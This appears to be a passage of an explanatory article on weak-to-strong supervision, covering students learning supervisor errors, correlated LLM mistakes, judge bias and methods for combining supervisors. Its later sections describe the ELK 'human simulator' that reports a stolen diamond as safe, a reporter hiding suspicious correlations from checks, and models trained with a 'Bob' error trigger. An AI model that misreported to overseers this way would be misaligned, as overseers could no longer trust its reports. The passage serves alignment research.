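An appendix to the same paper contains the closest counterpart in language models to shared and individual reader error. The researchers took the numbers that a language model computes internally for each of a set of science questions. The supervisors and the student were linear probes, simple classifiers that add up those numbers with adjustable weights. Each supervisor could use only some of the numbers, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labeled examples and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

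The researchers compared three kinds of labels:

- The supervisor's own answers, whose errors the student could reproduce perfectly.
- Correct answers with random ones flipped, until the labels were as accurate as the supervisor's.
- The answers of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers, with random flips added.

The table shows what a student with unlimited data would do if all three sets of labels were 68% accurate. In the mixed case, the supervisor's answers are right 80% of the time, and flipping a fifth of them lowers their accuracy to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

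| Errors in the labels | Student's accuracy | Student's agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | 68% | 100% |
| Random | 100% | 68% |
| Mixed | 80% | 80% |

The actual results followed this pattern. With reproducible errors, the student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the data were limited and the training method slightly discouraged large weights. With random errors, the student was much more accurate than its labels. Its expected agreement with them could not exceed their accuracy, because nothing in the questions predicts a random flip. With mixed errors, the student was nearly as accurate as the supervisor's labels were before the random flips.

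The mixed case resembles a training set labeled by many readers. The student averaged out the random errors but reproduced those that followed a pattern it could learn, so it was about as accurate as the readers' typical opinion.

Burns and colleagues also trained full language models on labels with different kinds of errors, always keeping the labels as accurate as a real weak supervisor's. Depending on the version, they put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, the shortest questions, random questions, or those where a model trained with correct labels was least certain or most confidently right. The PGR varied greatly. Students learned the errors on long questions very quickly, while students trained with random errors often kept improving throughout training.

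In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence stating the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student could match its training labels just by repeating that opinion. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The gains in the main experiments therefore depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to predict.

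### How many labels it takes to learn a supervisor's mistakes

According to EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, a student model could learn either the truth or its supervisor's rule from the labels. The student's earlier training favors the truth, which it can already represent easily, but the labels favor the supervisor's rule because only that rule also accounts for the mistakes.

An idealized calculation shows how the balance shifts. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 10% of questions. A student that has learned the truth sees those errors as noise, and the noise costs it

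−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits per label

A student that has learned the supervisor's exact rule saves these 0.47 bits per label, but it must first learn the rule. If learning the rule takes K more bits than learning the truth, imitation becomes the better explanation after about K/0.47 labels.

A simple pattern, such as being wrong on the longest questions, might take 20 bits to describe, so 43 labels would be enough to learn it. A large collection of unrelated quirks might take 10,000 bits and require about 21,000 labels. Real training doesn't weigh explanations this neatly, but the calculation is consistent with how quickly students learned the errors on long questions. It also suggests that good results with a small set of labels may not hold with a larger one.

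### Replications and similar models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The larger model did better than its supervisor on 21 of the 25 data sets. The other four were uninformative because every model was almost perfect on them.

The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 data sets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result, where the improvement was largest when the gap between supervisor and student was much wider. Most other changes didn't help. Training a new student on the first student's answers brought no consistent gain. The group also used simple classifiers to find the 10% of labels that fitted the student's internal representations worst, but dropping those labels gave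 worse results than keeping them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked why some pairs of models gain more than others in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks. Before training, they measured how similar each student's answers were to its supervisor's. Their measure works like kappa, but it estimates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy and accounts for their confidence.

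Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of it came from differences in accuracy, which affect both. After adjusting for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation. This modest relationship doesn't prove that similarity itself reduces the gain.

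The average accuracies show how much room for improvement remained.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or student trained on correct labels is right | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 46%. Where the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on correct labels was right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time and copied the mistake the other 28.1%. Where the supervisor was right but the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time. A weak supervisor can therefore teach a stronger model correct answers it would otherwise miss. Methods that make the student rely more on its own predictions could lose some of that benefit.

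### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using several supervisors would help more if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether errors were independent across more than 350 models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
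|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer or with the same basic design shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

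Part of the trend could come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as it improves. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, though it is still a shared error when many models choose the same one. Neither paper completely rules out these explanations.

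*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can hurt a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but that figure means little by itself, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time.

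Models from different companies can also be wrong on the same questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and four models from the two companies all got six of them wrong. The models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small, but the result is another reason not to treat agreement between companies' models as proof that an answer is right.

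Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong whenever it would have answered incorrectly itself. A consensus of readers has the same effect when it is the reference standard for a medical model.

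### Several supervisors, and better use of one

Researchers have tried to improve weak supervision by combining several supervisors. *EnsemW2S* (2025) merges the predictions of several weak models token by token. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adjusts each supervisor's weight during the student's training, because supervisors can become less reliable on unfamiliar data.

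Adding a supervisor can help even if it is less accurate than the others. For squared error, Li and Cai prove that a new supervisor improves the best existing mixture exactly when

average of (mixture's error × new supervisor's error) < average of (mixture's error)²

This calculation counts only the parts of the errors that the student can represent. Suppose the mixture has a mean squared error of 4, the new supervisor has one of 9, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average product of their errors is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3, which is less than 4, so adding the new supervisor helps. The gain is small, since even the best weight for the new supervisor, one seventh, only lowers the mean squared error from 4 to 3.86. If the correlation were above 0.67, adding the new supervisor would not help.

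Other methods try to identify a single supervisor's bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict whether each label is correct, then trains the student only on those that seem trustworthy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) predicts which questions the student can already answer and uses the student's own answers for those.

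Wrong labels tend to be concentrated on hard questions, so filtering them out also removes hard questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that this can leave the student with too few difficult problems to learn from. The paper's method improves both the labels and the selection of questions, and it reached a PGR of up to 100% for some models on two sets of mathematics problems.

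The largest improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent a combined 800 hours on the same problem, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming.

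One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates the supervisor's error rates directly. It is similar to Dawid and Skene's procedure, but the strong model's own opinion takes the place of other readers, and the estimated error rates can vary from question to question. Suppose the strong model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, and the supervisor says "yes". If the supervisor says "yes" to 80% of such questions when that is correct and to 40% when it isn't, the new probability is

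0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then uses the student's answers to re-estimate the error rates. If the student and supervisor share an error, this procedure will make the student assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

The PGR of 0.97 doesn't show that weak labels alone were enough, because the agents also got feedback based on the correct labels. They never saw those labels, but they could have their predictions scored against them as often as they liked, and they used the scores to decide which methods to keep. When Wen and colleagues applied the method that estimates error rates to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that their way of eliciting the strong model's judgment was too crude.

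### When people are the supervisors

A small model's mistakes may be a poor substitute for human ones. Language models learn from text written by people, so they may already predict people's beliefs well, including the mistaken ones. In the calculation above, human errors would then take few extra bits to learn, and the model would start imitating them early. Burns and colleagues name this as one of the main reasons their experiments may be too optimistic.

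Christiano, Cotra and Xu had already described the danger with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show after any action it takes. Its developers train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they use people's answers as the training labels.

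The reporter could learn to be a "direct translator", which puts the system's information about the vault into words, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so the diamond still appears to be there, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

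The human simulator and the direct translator give identical answers whenever people can judge the situation correctly, so correct labels from such cases can't separate them. A labeling mistake makes training favor the simulator, because the simulator predicts the mistake and the translator does not.

A medical model that perfectly predicts its readers' call rate is a human simulator of this kind, because it reproduces their typical opinion, including the errors they share.

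A model that has learned to give wrong answers may still represent the correct ones internally. Burns and colleagues trained a model on weak labels, then used correct labels to fit a linear probe to its activations. The probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a probe on the model before that training, so the weak labels had made the correct answers easier to find. A model trained entirely on correct labels was right 82% of the time.

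*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes a stricter test by Mallen and Belrose, who trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A probe trained on questions without "Bob" could recover correct answers to questions with it. This is encouraging because the probe had no correct labels for the questions the model answered wrongly. But the training deliberately taught these models both the right and the wrong answers. A model that could predict its labels without the right answer might not represent that answer at all.

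Another reply is to reward the reporter for being simple or fast, in the hope that telling the truth takes less work than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues answer that whether it does depends on how the system represents the world. If the system tracks the vault atom by atom, finding the diamond among the atoms could take more computation than working out what a person would think of the video.

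Developers could also look for inconsistent answers. Suppose the system predicts that a certain action has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and, independently, a 1% chance of successfully protecting the diamond. People who don't understand the action consider both equally unlikely. Whenever the video shows a safe diamond, the human simulator therefore gives the two explanations about equal probability. Over many cases, it reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time.

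The direct translator's answers don't have this gap, so developers could penalize a reporter whose answers do. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could learn to detect which correlations look suspicious and adjust its answers to hide them.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews further proposals from a contest, including one to reward answers that change with the system's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the video. Like the other counterexamples, it shows that a method could fail, but not that it usually would.

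Some researchers avoid using human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label a set of questions itself and then removes contradictions between the answers. It repeatedly trains the model on part of the set and uses it to relabel the rest, so that the answers come to predict one another. This avoids mistakes that people make but the model does not. However, a false belief that fits with the model's other answers can remain, and a model that learned from human text may have many such beliefs.

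*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps the human labels but tells the model during training how good the oversight behind each one was. After training, developers would ask the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The model would have to infer what a better evaluator would notice from the differences between poor and good ones. If even the best evaluators in training share a mistake, their labels don't show the model that an ideal evaluator would avoid it.
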